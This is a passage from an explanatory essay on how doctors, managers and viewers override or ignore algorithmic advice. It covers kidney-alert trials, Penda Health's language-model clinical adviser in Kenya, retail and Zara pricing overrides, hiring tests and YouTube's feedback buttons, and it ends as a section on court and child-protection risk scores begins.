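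The planned test was for any difference among the six hospitals, and its result was borderline (P = 0.05). The researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the P value of 0.003 for that division does not account for the other ways they could have grouped them. Overall, 8.9% of patients died both with alerts and with usual care. Among patients with alerts, the non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths than the usual-care death rates would predict, and the teaching hospitals had about 27 fewer. If the alerts caused the extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, they may also have prevented about as many at the teaching hospitals. Both differences may instead be largely chance.

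The overall result is therefore much more reliable than the one for the two hospitals. Wilson and colleagues call the subgroup findings "hypothesis generating", but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which their evidence is too weak to support. The ethics boards had allowed the trial to enrol people without their consent because they considered the alert unlikely to affect patients' welfare. The suspected harm emerged only because the trial compared deaths with and without the alert, a comparison that cannot be made from an override log.

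The same team then tried more specific advice. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) included 5,060 people with acute kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys: NSAIDs, certain blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The new alert prompted doctors to stop these drugs. Within a day, doctors had stopped at least one of them for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without it.

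The alert changed the decision for only about five of every 100 patients. Without the control group, a hospital might have credited it with all 61 whose drugs were stopped. NSAIDs left the least room for improvement, since doctors stopped them for 79% of patients without the alert and 82% with it.

In the alert group, 23.1% of patients died, received dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 25.3% in the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Patients taking proton pump inhibitors seemed to benefit, with rates of 27% with the alert and 31% with usual care, though this subgroup result needs confirmation. The alert raised the share who stopped taking these drugs only from 17% to 22%, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping them explained about a tenth of the benefit.

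Deaths were slightly less common with the new alert (10.0% versus 11.2%). This does little to settle the earlier question, because the second trial took place at only four hospitals, and their relative sizes suggest they were the four teaching hospitals from the first trial, where alerts had not appeared to do harm.

### Recent evidence on hard stops

Few studies have compared hard stops with soft alerts directly. Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review by Yale researchers of 32 papers on hard stops, only four of which made this comparison. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found no difference. None of the four compared how often the two kinds of alert led to patient harm, the problem that ended the warfarin trial.

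Staff also found ways around hard stops. In one hospital, clinicians had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note, so they avoided the template that asked for it. In another, researchers suspected that people entered false data to stay below the level that would trigger the block. A false entry leaves a worse record than an ordinary override because it hides the fact that a doctor bypassed a warning and makes it look as if the patient never needed one. According to Bresnick, hospitals where staff were more willing to accept hard stops attributed this to involving them in the design and responding quickly to their feedback. This fits Hirschman's idea that people have more reason to complain when they cannot easily walk away, though the suspected false entries suggest that some staff bypassed hard stops without complaining.

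A more recent review of alerts in general, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing. The proportion was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13) than among studies that compared periods before and after an alert or followed trends over time (50 of 56), where it is easier to mistake other changes for an effect of the alert. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Bell and colleagues class the nearly hard stop as improving prescribing but not patient outcomes.

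The results are weaker for alerts meant to discourage unnecessary care. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a December 2025 review of work in primary care, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of such alerts.

A hospital in New York State has since compared a soft and a hard stop for the same test, which detects *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. A positive test can be misleading in a patient on laxatives, because laxatives also cause diarrhoea and some people carry the bacterium without being ill. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, report that 35 of 89 patients with positive tests had taken laxatives in the previous two days. The hospital first introduced a soft alert against testing patients on laxatives. For six months, a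 doctor also contacted everyone who ignored the alert and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital's standardised infection rate did not change. The hospital then blocked these tests, and the rate fell significantly.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The measure also favours the hard stop, because hospitals report these infections by counting positive tests, and blocking tests can lower the reported rate even if just as many patients are ill. American hospitals face financial penalties for high rates, so the hospital gains from the lower figure. A patient on laxatives who does have the infection may go without treatment, and Sonia and colleagues do not report how many infections the block caused doctors to miss.

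## A language-model adviser in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check almost every part of a patient's visit. Most of the hospital trials tested a warning about only one pair of drugs, one condition or one test. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe largely on their own. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends their notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes and suggests corrections. Clinicians have always been free to reject the suggestions, but Penda has changed how easily clinicians can overlook them.

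### Advice on request

Penda introduced version 1 in February 2024. Clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button and chose what to get feedback on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. That figure probably describes version 1's last months, because *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over its first eight months.

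In interviews with Obong'o and colleagues, some clinicians said they asked for advice only when a case seemed complex or unclear. This saves time, but a clinician who wrongly thinks a case is simple never sees the advice that might correct the mistake. Clinicians also complained that the software suggested drugs they could not get in Kenya and that it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

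Clinicians could give each response a thumbs up or down. They rated 31% of responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had outside Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used version 1. The doctors judged 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, most often because they recommended an unsuitable drug. Penda's own staff had found no harmful advice in an earlier audit of 100 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain some, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

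The outside review suggests that clinicians were bad at choosing which advice to ignore. The final notes included at least some of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). But when a clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient, the advice reduced or removed that risk only 22% of the time. In 362 visits, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan even though the software had given helpful advice.

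The gap is probably smaller than it looks. A clinician had to change a plan to benefit from good advice, whereas some of the harmful responses only endorsed a mistake already in the notes. A clinician who ignored such a response and left the notes alone could appear to have followed it. The researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had rated most serious and found that most involved omissions of this sort, not new dangerous suggestions. Follow-up checks found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

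### Traffic lights

Penda's remedy was to stop waiting for clinicians to ask. Version 2, which it introduced in January 2025, checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and moves on. It then shows one of three colours:

- Green is a tick, and the clinician need do nothing.
- Yellow is a bell, which the clinician can open or leave alone.
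- Red is a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then leave everything as it was, so red is still a soft alert.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. With version 1, she would have had to ask for advice about what looked like a cold.

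Penda also had to avoid alert fatigue. In early tests, the software gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not fill in a busy clinic, so Penda made the alert criteria less strict. Another fault created a loop in which acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. The green tick was a late addition; without it, clinicians waited to see whether a warning was coming.

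Late advice is much harder to follow than early advice, though no harder to ignore. Penda first tried checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

### Measuring disregard

Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, checking their notes and storing its responses but showing them nothing. Penda could therefore see which alerts these clinicians would have received, and how many of the problems they fixed without any alert.

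Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last check of at least one part of the notes came back red. If a clinician acts on a red alert, the software checks the updated notes and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit counts as left in red.

Shadow mode, in which nobody sees the alerts, provides a baseline for this rate. Suppose that 45 of every 100 visits start with a red alert, and 20 still have one at the end when clinicians can see the alerts. If the number falls only to 40 in shadow mode, clinicians would have fixed five of those visits anyway, so the alerts account for 20 of the 25 fixed visits.

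Penda's managers could also read the notes, the alert and the final decision for more than 8,000 checks a day, which is far more than hospital logs of dismissed drug alerts usually offer. The rate of visits left in red is less informative, because the clinician may have never seen the alert, seen it but not read it, or read it and disagreed. The rate also counts correct overrides as failures.

Korom and colleagues compared the colours with the judgement of doctors who knew nothing about AI Consult. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment plan was left in red, 54% where it was left in yellow and 34% where it was left in green. For diagnoses, the error rates were 46%, 35% and 21%. Errors in the choice of tests occurred in about 30% of visits, whatever the colour. A red alert about treatment was therefore informative, but about a third of the plans left in red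 had no serious error.

### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues followed this rollout from 30 January to 18 April 2025. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups, 20,589 with AI and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, so 20,589 probably has two digits swapped.

At first the alerts had little effect, and both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. OpenAI says that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were. But the software also slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and it sometimes failed to show alerts. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. So some of the advice that clinicians seemed to ignore had reached them too late or not at all.

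Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and stopped alerts that made no sense in its clinics, such as those about missing blood pressure readings for children. From March, it also had colleagues coach the clinicians and managers praise those who used the tool well, and it gave each clinician a personal left-in-red rate and a ranking against the others. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

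The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. If clinicians with AI had fixed problems only as often as those without it, this change alone would have lowered their left-in-red rate to about 30%. By this rough calculation, half of the drop in the left-in-red rate came from avoiding red alerts in the first place and half from responding to them.

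To measure the effect on care, 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the AI group.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

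The first month's reduction in treatment errors could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% increase to an 11.1% reduction. In the main period the interval is a 6.8% to 18.3% reduction, and the estimated effect is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Coaching plausibly made the difference, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of the software repairs, which Penda made within the same few weeks, or of the practice clinicians were gaining. The two intervals also overlap.

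Some of the gain may reflect changes in the notes more than in the care. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, and the doctors could judge only what was written. When language models rated the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had adapted their notes to the tool, which is itself a language model. The median visit also took longer in the AI group, 16.4 minutes against 13.0. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer.

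The ranking made red alerts less ignorable, even though dismissing one was as quick as before. A clinician who rightly rejected an alert got a worse score. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians had a left-in-red rate of zero. Since about a third of the treatment plans left in red had no serious error, some of these clinicians may have been giving in to alerts they should have rejected. The clinicians with the highest rates improved for a while and then slipped back.

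OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the doctors who rated the visits. It also advised Penda on developing AI Consult and sells access to the model the software uses. Random assignment and blind rating leave less room for bias, but OpenAI has too much at stake to be a neutral evaluator.

### Harm after unheeded alerts

Penda's staff filed 12 reports of harm or possible harm to patients during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Reviewers concluded that the software's advice had not caused harm in any of them. In three of the AI group's cases, however, red or yellow alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them.

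One of the three was the death of an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, when alerts did not always appear and Penda did not yet track whether clinicians had acknowledged them. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the software, running in shadow mode, had logged several red alerts that nobody could see.

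These two patients were in much the same position, although one clinician was free to ignore the alerts and the other never saw them. Without a record of what appeared on the screen, Penda could not tell whether it needed to fix its software or persuade its clinicians to heed the alerts.

In three other cases in the AI group, the software failed to suggest a safer course. In one of them, a pregnant patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months.

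Penda's clinicians remained responsible for every decision, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so much of the pressure to improve the software had to come from Penda. Penda built version 2 partly because it found that clinicians were ignoring correct advice from version 1, which counts against the idea that ignoring advice always hides a problem. But Penda discovered this by reading case records. If it had relied on the thumbs-up ratings, it would have thought almost everything was fine.

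### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether version 2 helped patients. The trial involved 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

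The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

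The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's, and another supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. If patients at some clinics were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever treated them, the raw percentages would be misleading. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

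A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified.

Clinicians therefore departed from at least some of the advice in 805 cases, but the panel approved only 284 decisions in all. Even if all 284 were departures, the panel judged at least 521 of the 805 departures (65%) unjustified. That is a poor result for the safeguard claim, though the panel worked from written records and may have missed good reasons that clinicians did not note. Advice can also be safe without being useful. Njeri told NPR that she finds about half the recommendations helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong.

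Only a person can do much of what AI Consult recommends, such as listening to a child's heart, so the software could not simply act by itself, even though bad advice was much rarer than unjustified disregard. It could impose hard stops on prescriptions, but if every red alert were a hard stop, about one block in 24 would enforce advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate.

### Why patients did not clearly benefit

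Clinicians followed at least part of the advice in 77% of the cases that the panel reviewed, but disregarding the rest probably weakened any benefit. In a separate review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI. But clinicians with AI were no better than those without it at choosing when to give antibiotics to patients with a fever, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

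Better decisions may also have made little difference to how patients felt two weeks later. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves. Patients' behaviour is an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. In the 2025 study, patients who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only suitable ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they expected.

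The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial has even less statistical power if clinicians ignore good advice. Suppose that following all of AI Consult's good advice would halve the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%, but clinicians follow only enough to get half that benefit. The rate would then fall to 1.5%, and a trial would need more than four times as many patients to detect this reliably as to detect a fall to 1%. A null result in a trial of this size therefore leaves it unclear whether the advice was of little use or clinicians ignored too much of it.

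The control group also had experience with AI advice. Clinicians who worked at Penda in 2024 had access to version 1, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some control clinicians had probably just spent 11 weeks using version 2. If they remembered what they had learned, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

Coaching may explain why the 2025 study found fewer errors while the trial found no clear benefit, since Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice. Visit lengths fit this explanation. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI spent over three minutes longer on each visit, apparently because they were dealing with alerts, whereas the median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

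But the studies measured different things. The 2025 study counted errors in clinicians' notes, while the trial counted treatment failures. The trial's own review of notes also favoured AI, and the 2025 study found no clear benefit for patients either, even with coaching. The 20% and 23% figures are not comparable, because the first is the share of visits left in red and the second is a panel's judgement of the share of red alerts that clinicians did not follow. To find out what coaching adds, Penda would have to give all its clinicians AI Consult, coach a randomly chosen half, and compare how their patients fared. It would also need to check how often each half accepted wrong advice.

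## Recommendations overridden by managers and by users of online feeds

Penda's researchers had trouble showing whether ignoring good advice harmed patients. A retailer can measure the effect of overrides more easily, because it can apply its managers' overrides in some shops, ignore them in others and compare the profits.

### Car parts that merchants refused to remove

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at an American retailer of car parts. The company's software recommended slow-selling parts to remove from particular shops. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), it forecast demand from data such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The merchants who chose the stock could reject the software's advice,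 and did more than half the time.

For each product in the experiment, the company followed the software in a random 15% of shops and the merchants in the other 85%. The 12-month experiment covered more than 30,000 products, but the main analysis used about 4,400 that the software had flagged in at least 30 shops.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market, but the great majority of parts were established or in decline, and the software did better on those.

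The merchants had information about new parts that the software lacked. A new part has no sales history to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, and the dealer buys them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer sees early demand before the retailer does. Merchants learn about this demand from their suppliers. They have no such advantage with a part that has been on the shelves for ten years.

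A company would do better to let merchants override the software on new parts but not on old ones. If it looked only at the average effect of overrides, it might abolish them and lose the gain on new parts. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found a similar pattern at a large retailer. Managers improved on the software's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but they did harm when other people put pressure on them or when their incentives conflicted with the company's.

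### Changing a forecast instead of a decision

Merchants did better in a later experiment that gave them a different kind of override. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated stock levels from the adjusted forecast. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without human changes.

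The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, who changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products. The 10% of products with the highest gross margins produced about two thirds of the net gain from these changes, and the top 20% produced nearly all of it. The changes lost money on some low-margin products. The company could therefore have kept almost all the benefit by asking merchants to review only the top 20%.

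The experiments differ in too many ways to show that changing an input is better than rejecting an output. But a changed forecast leaves a more useful record of the override than a refusal to remove a part, which gives the company only a yes or a no. If a merchant raises a forecast from 40 to 60 and the shops sell 58, the company learns that the merchant had information missing from the forecast.

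Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when such changes make forecasts more accurate. Write *ε* for the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and *η* for the amount the merchant adds or subtracts. The error after the change is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

The merchant's changes always add var(*η*). They reduce the total only if the covariance is below −½ var(*η*), so merchants must lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to offset the noise they add.

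A merchant can know a good deal that a forecasting algorithm doesn't and still fail to improve its forecasts by adjusting them. Suppose every forecast is off by 10, half of them too high and half too low, and the merchant moves each one by 10. A move in the right direction removes the error, and a move in the wrong direction increases it to 20. The average squared error is 100 before any adjustment. It rises to 200 if the merchant guesses the direction at random, and stays at 100 if the merchant is right three times in four.

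The merchants in the experiment passed this test. Their changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130. For new products, the average squared error (adjusted for the number of shops) fell from 5.98 to 2.35, but for established ones it barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25.

### Habit at Zara

Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, often rejected their pricing software's advice out of habit. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how the managers set prices in end-of-season clearance sales. The software recommended the prices forecast to bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

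Zara still left the final decision to a manager for each country. Prices that take effect automatically can be badly wrong. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention software that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and an error that set the price of thousands of products to a penny and cost small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who glanced at these prices would have stopped them from taking effect.

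Managers earned more when their revenue was higher, so Zara expected them to follow the software without being told to. In the winter 2010 sales, which covered 56 countries, managers followed 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% where it used franchises. Managers often cut prices that the software had advised leaving unchanged.

These cuts fitted the rule managers had used before the software arrived, which was to divide the remaining stock by the current rate of sales and reduce the price if the stock would outlast the sale. Even with the software, each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out made an override about one percentage point more likely. But clearing the shelves and maximising revenue are different goals. A shop that sells 60 of 100 shirts at €15 takes €900 and has 40 left over, while one that sells all 100 at €8 takes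 €800.

The old rule also let managers merge groups of products at one price, so they had fewer prices to set. In countries with Zara's own shops, managers overrode the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set, which suggests they went back to this shortcut when busy. Franchise managers overrode slightly less often, perhaps because they were glad to hand over the work.

Zara twice changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added a revenue score, which compared the sale's takings with what the stock would have fetched at full price, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it showed the manager's score from the previous year beside the current one. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose 9 to 10 percentage points more than it did in countries where Zara owned the shops. A score of 47 is hard to interpret alone, but a manager who got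 52 last year can see that the result is worse.

The evidence for this second change is good but not conclusive. Zara introduced it everywhere at once, so the comparison is valid only if the two kinds of country would otherwise have followed similar trends. Franchise managers who had followed the least advice improved by 15 points, while those who had followed the most fell by about five. Part of that pattern may be chance, since extreme groups tend to move back towards the average.

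Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured whether managers followed the advice, but didn't assess whether each override was correct. The pilot suggests that the software's price was usually better, though some overrides were probably correct. Revenue scores improved between 2010 and 2013 as managers followed more of the advice, but other things also changed in those years.

Zara used its override record to improve the screen but didn't change the pricing method. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite five studies at other organisations in which overrides exposed a fault in the algorithm, such as an omitted cost, and led to a better algorithm. An override record can therefore point to a problem with the software or with its users.

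### Managers who overruled a hiring test

An override is harder to judge when nobody can observe the alternative. If a manager rejects one applicant and hires another, the firm never learns how the rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) made an indirect comparison in *Discretion in Hiring*.

A study of 15 firms looked at hiring for routine service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The test was useful because workers hired after the firms introduced it stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the typical worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first few weeks in paid training.

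Hoffman and colleagues then looked at about 91,000 hires by 445 managers. For each hire, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better colour who was passed over, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. If four green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, a manager who hires one of each has passed over three greens for a yellow, which makes three exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made eight, so the exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The average rate was 22%.

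A manager may overrule a hiring test because of something learned in the interview, or because of a bias or a mistake. If knowledge were the only reason, managers who made more exceptions should end up with better workers. Instead, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had hires whose jobs were about 6% shorter.

A second comparison used applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed roughly 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could easily be chance.

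Managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Six of the firms supplied data on output per hour for some of their workers, and Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence there that exceptions raised output. A more serious problem is that the data do not include job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green applicant has turned the job down appears to have overruled the test. But the result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

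Some managers may well have had good information when they made exceptions, even if this doesn't show in the average result. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply to skilled work. The managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. A firm could send each manager a list of past exceptions and how long those workers stayed, at almost no cost because it already has the data.

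### Advice that people never see

A developer can also use a record of overrides to decide when to give advice. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) presents a system that offers advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with systems that gave advice in a fixed way.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an adviser that estimates how likely a particular person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their first judgment, given the person's confidence and the model's. The adviser then weighs the expected benefit of the recommendation against the burden of interrupting the person.

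A simplified version shows what follows. On a yes-or-no question, let *q* be the chance that the contradicting advice is right, so that the person is right with probability 1 − *q*. Let *s* be the chance that the person switches, whether or not the advice is right, *L* the harm from a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of reading the advice. Offering it is worthwhile when

*s*(2*q* − 1)*L* > *c*.

When *q* is 0.8, *L* is 1 and *c* is 0.05, the left side is 0.3 for a person who switches half the time, so the adviser should speak. For a very confident person who switches only one time in twenty, the left side is 0.03, so the adviser should stay silent, even though its advice is four times as likely to be right as wrong.

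This saves time and may reduce alert fatigue, but the people who most stubbornly reject good advice stop receiving it and stop appearing in the override record. A hospital that ran its dose warnings this way could see its override rate fall while the same overdoses went through. Giving *L* a realistic value fixes this. If a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful as a wrong answer in this example, the left side rises to 3 and the warning appears. The outcome depends on what the developer counts as harm and how much weight the developer gives it.

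### What a skipped video changes

Online feeds take this kind of adjustment much further. A viewer who looks at 20 recommended videos and opens one has ignored 19, and the service uses all 20 responses to choose what comes next. Engineers call this implicit feedback because it comes from behaviour rather than stated opinions. Coding assistants can collect similar feedback when programmers accept or reject suggestions. Giving this feedback takes far less effort than typing a comment, as doctors do when they override an alert.

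Real feeds combine many models, but a simple one could work like this:

1. The system describes each video by a list of numbers, *v*, which might reflect how much it has to do with cooking or football. It describes the viewer's tastes by a matching list, *u*.
2. It combines the two lists to estimate *p*, the probability that the viewer will open the video.
3. It ranks the videos by *p* and puts the highest at the top.
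4. It records *y* = 1 if the viewer opens a video and *y* = 0 if the viewer scrolls past.
5. It replaces *u* with *u* + *k*(*y* − *p*)*v*, where *k* is a small number that controls how fast it learns.

If the system predicts a 30% chance that a viewer will open a cooking video and the viewer skips it, *y* − *p* is −0.3, and the viewer's profile moves a little away from cooking. Other videos with a similar *v* also drop in the ranking. If the viewer opens it, *y* − *p* is 0.7, so one click outweighs two skips. Skipping a video with a predicted chance of only 2% changes almost nothing, because *y* − *p* is just −0.02.

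A skip is easy to misread. A viewer who skips a cooking video may dislike cooking, may have seen the video already, or may never have looked at that part of the screen. A click is ambiguous too, because people sometimes regret opening a video.

A "not interested" button gives viewers a way to be explicit, but the operator decides what the button does. It might hide that one video, hide the whole channel, or feed into the ranking. In the last case, the operator could score each video as

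expected minutes watched − *w* × probability of a "not interested" click.

A system might expect a viewer to watch a sensational video for 3 minutes on average, with a 5% chance of a "not interested" click, and a calmer one for 1.6 minutes, with a 0.5% chance. If *w* is 20, the sensational video scores 2 and the calmer one 1.5. If *w* is 40, they score 1 and 1.4, so the order reverses only because the operator has given complaints more weight, with no change in what viewers do.

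### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

In 2022 Mozilla tested how much YouTube's buttons change its recommendations. For *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data about their YouTube use through a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* explains that the button looked the same to everyone who had agreed to take part in the research, but sent YouTube different signals for different groups and no signal for a comparison group.

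That group is essential, because recommendations change all the time. Engadget reports how many unwanted recommendations each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted recommendations that viewers in the comparison group got, similar viewers who sent "not interested" got about 89. "Not interested" was the least effective button, even though its name best describes what an annoyed viewer wants to say.

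Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people. According to DataEthics.eu, 39.3% felt that the controls did not affect their recommendations at all. Mozilla concluded that people who feel this way are "right", which its own figures don't fully support. Preventing 43% of unwanted recommendations is a substantial effect, even though more than half still get through.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. The objection has some merit. If a viewer rejects one video about a war and YouTube hides only that video, the button has done what its designers intended, but researchers looking for similar videos will still count a failure. However, the viewer may have wanted to see less of the war and has no way of knowing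 that the button doesn't do that.

Some participants told Mozilla that they tried to avoid unwanted recommendations by watching videos while logged out or through a VPN, which hides their location. This is close to Hirschman's exit, and it makes the record worse because YouTube receives less information about the viewers unhappy enough to go to this trouble than about everyone else.

YouTube had plenty of data; Mozilla alone analysed almost 568 million videos. It differs from the car-parts retailer in who bears the loss from a bad recommendation. The retailer loses money on a part that nobody buys, so it had a reason to measure the profit from each override and find out when its merchants were right. An advertising-funded feed can profit from a video that the viewer later regrets watching. If its operator ranks videos by viewing time, each skip helps the system find something the viewer will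 watch for longer but may not be glad to have seen. The operator could include satisfaction surveys in the score, but it would have to accept some loss of viewing time whenever satisfaction and viewing time conflict.

With autoplay, the next video starts unless the viewer stops it, so the system decides what plays instead of only recommending it. Someone who falls asleep with autoplay on may have hours of viewing recorded, and a system that treats viewing time as approval will then recommend similar videos.

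## Risk scores in courts and child protection

Child-protection workers and judges may disregard the software that advises them, just as a viewer may ignore a video recommendation. The viewer loses very little by ignoring a good recommendation, but a mistake by a caseworker or judge can leave a child in danger or put a harmless person in jail.

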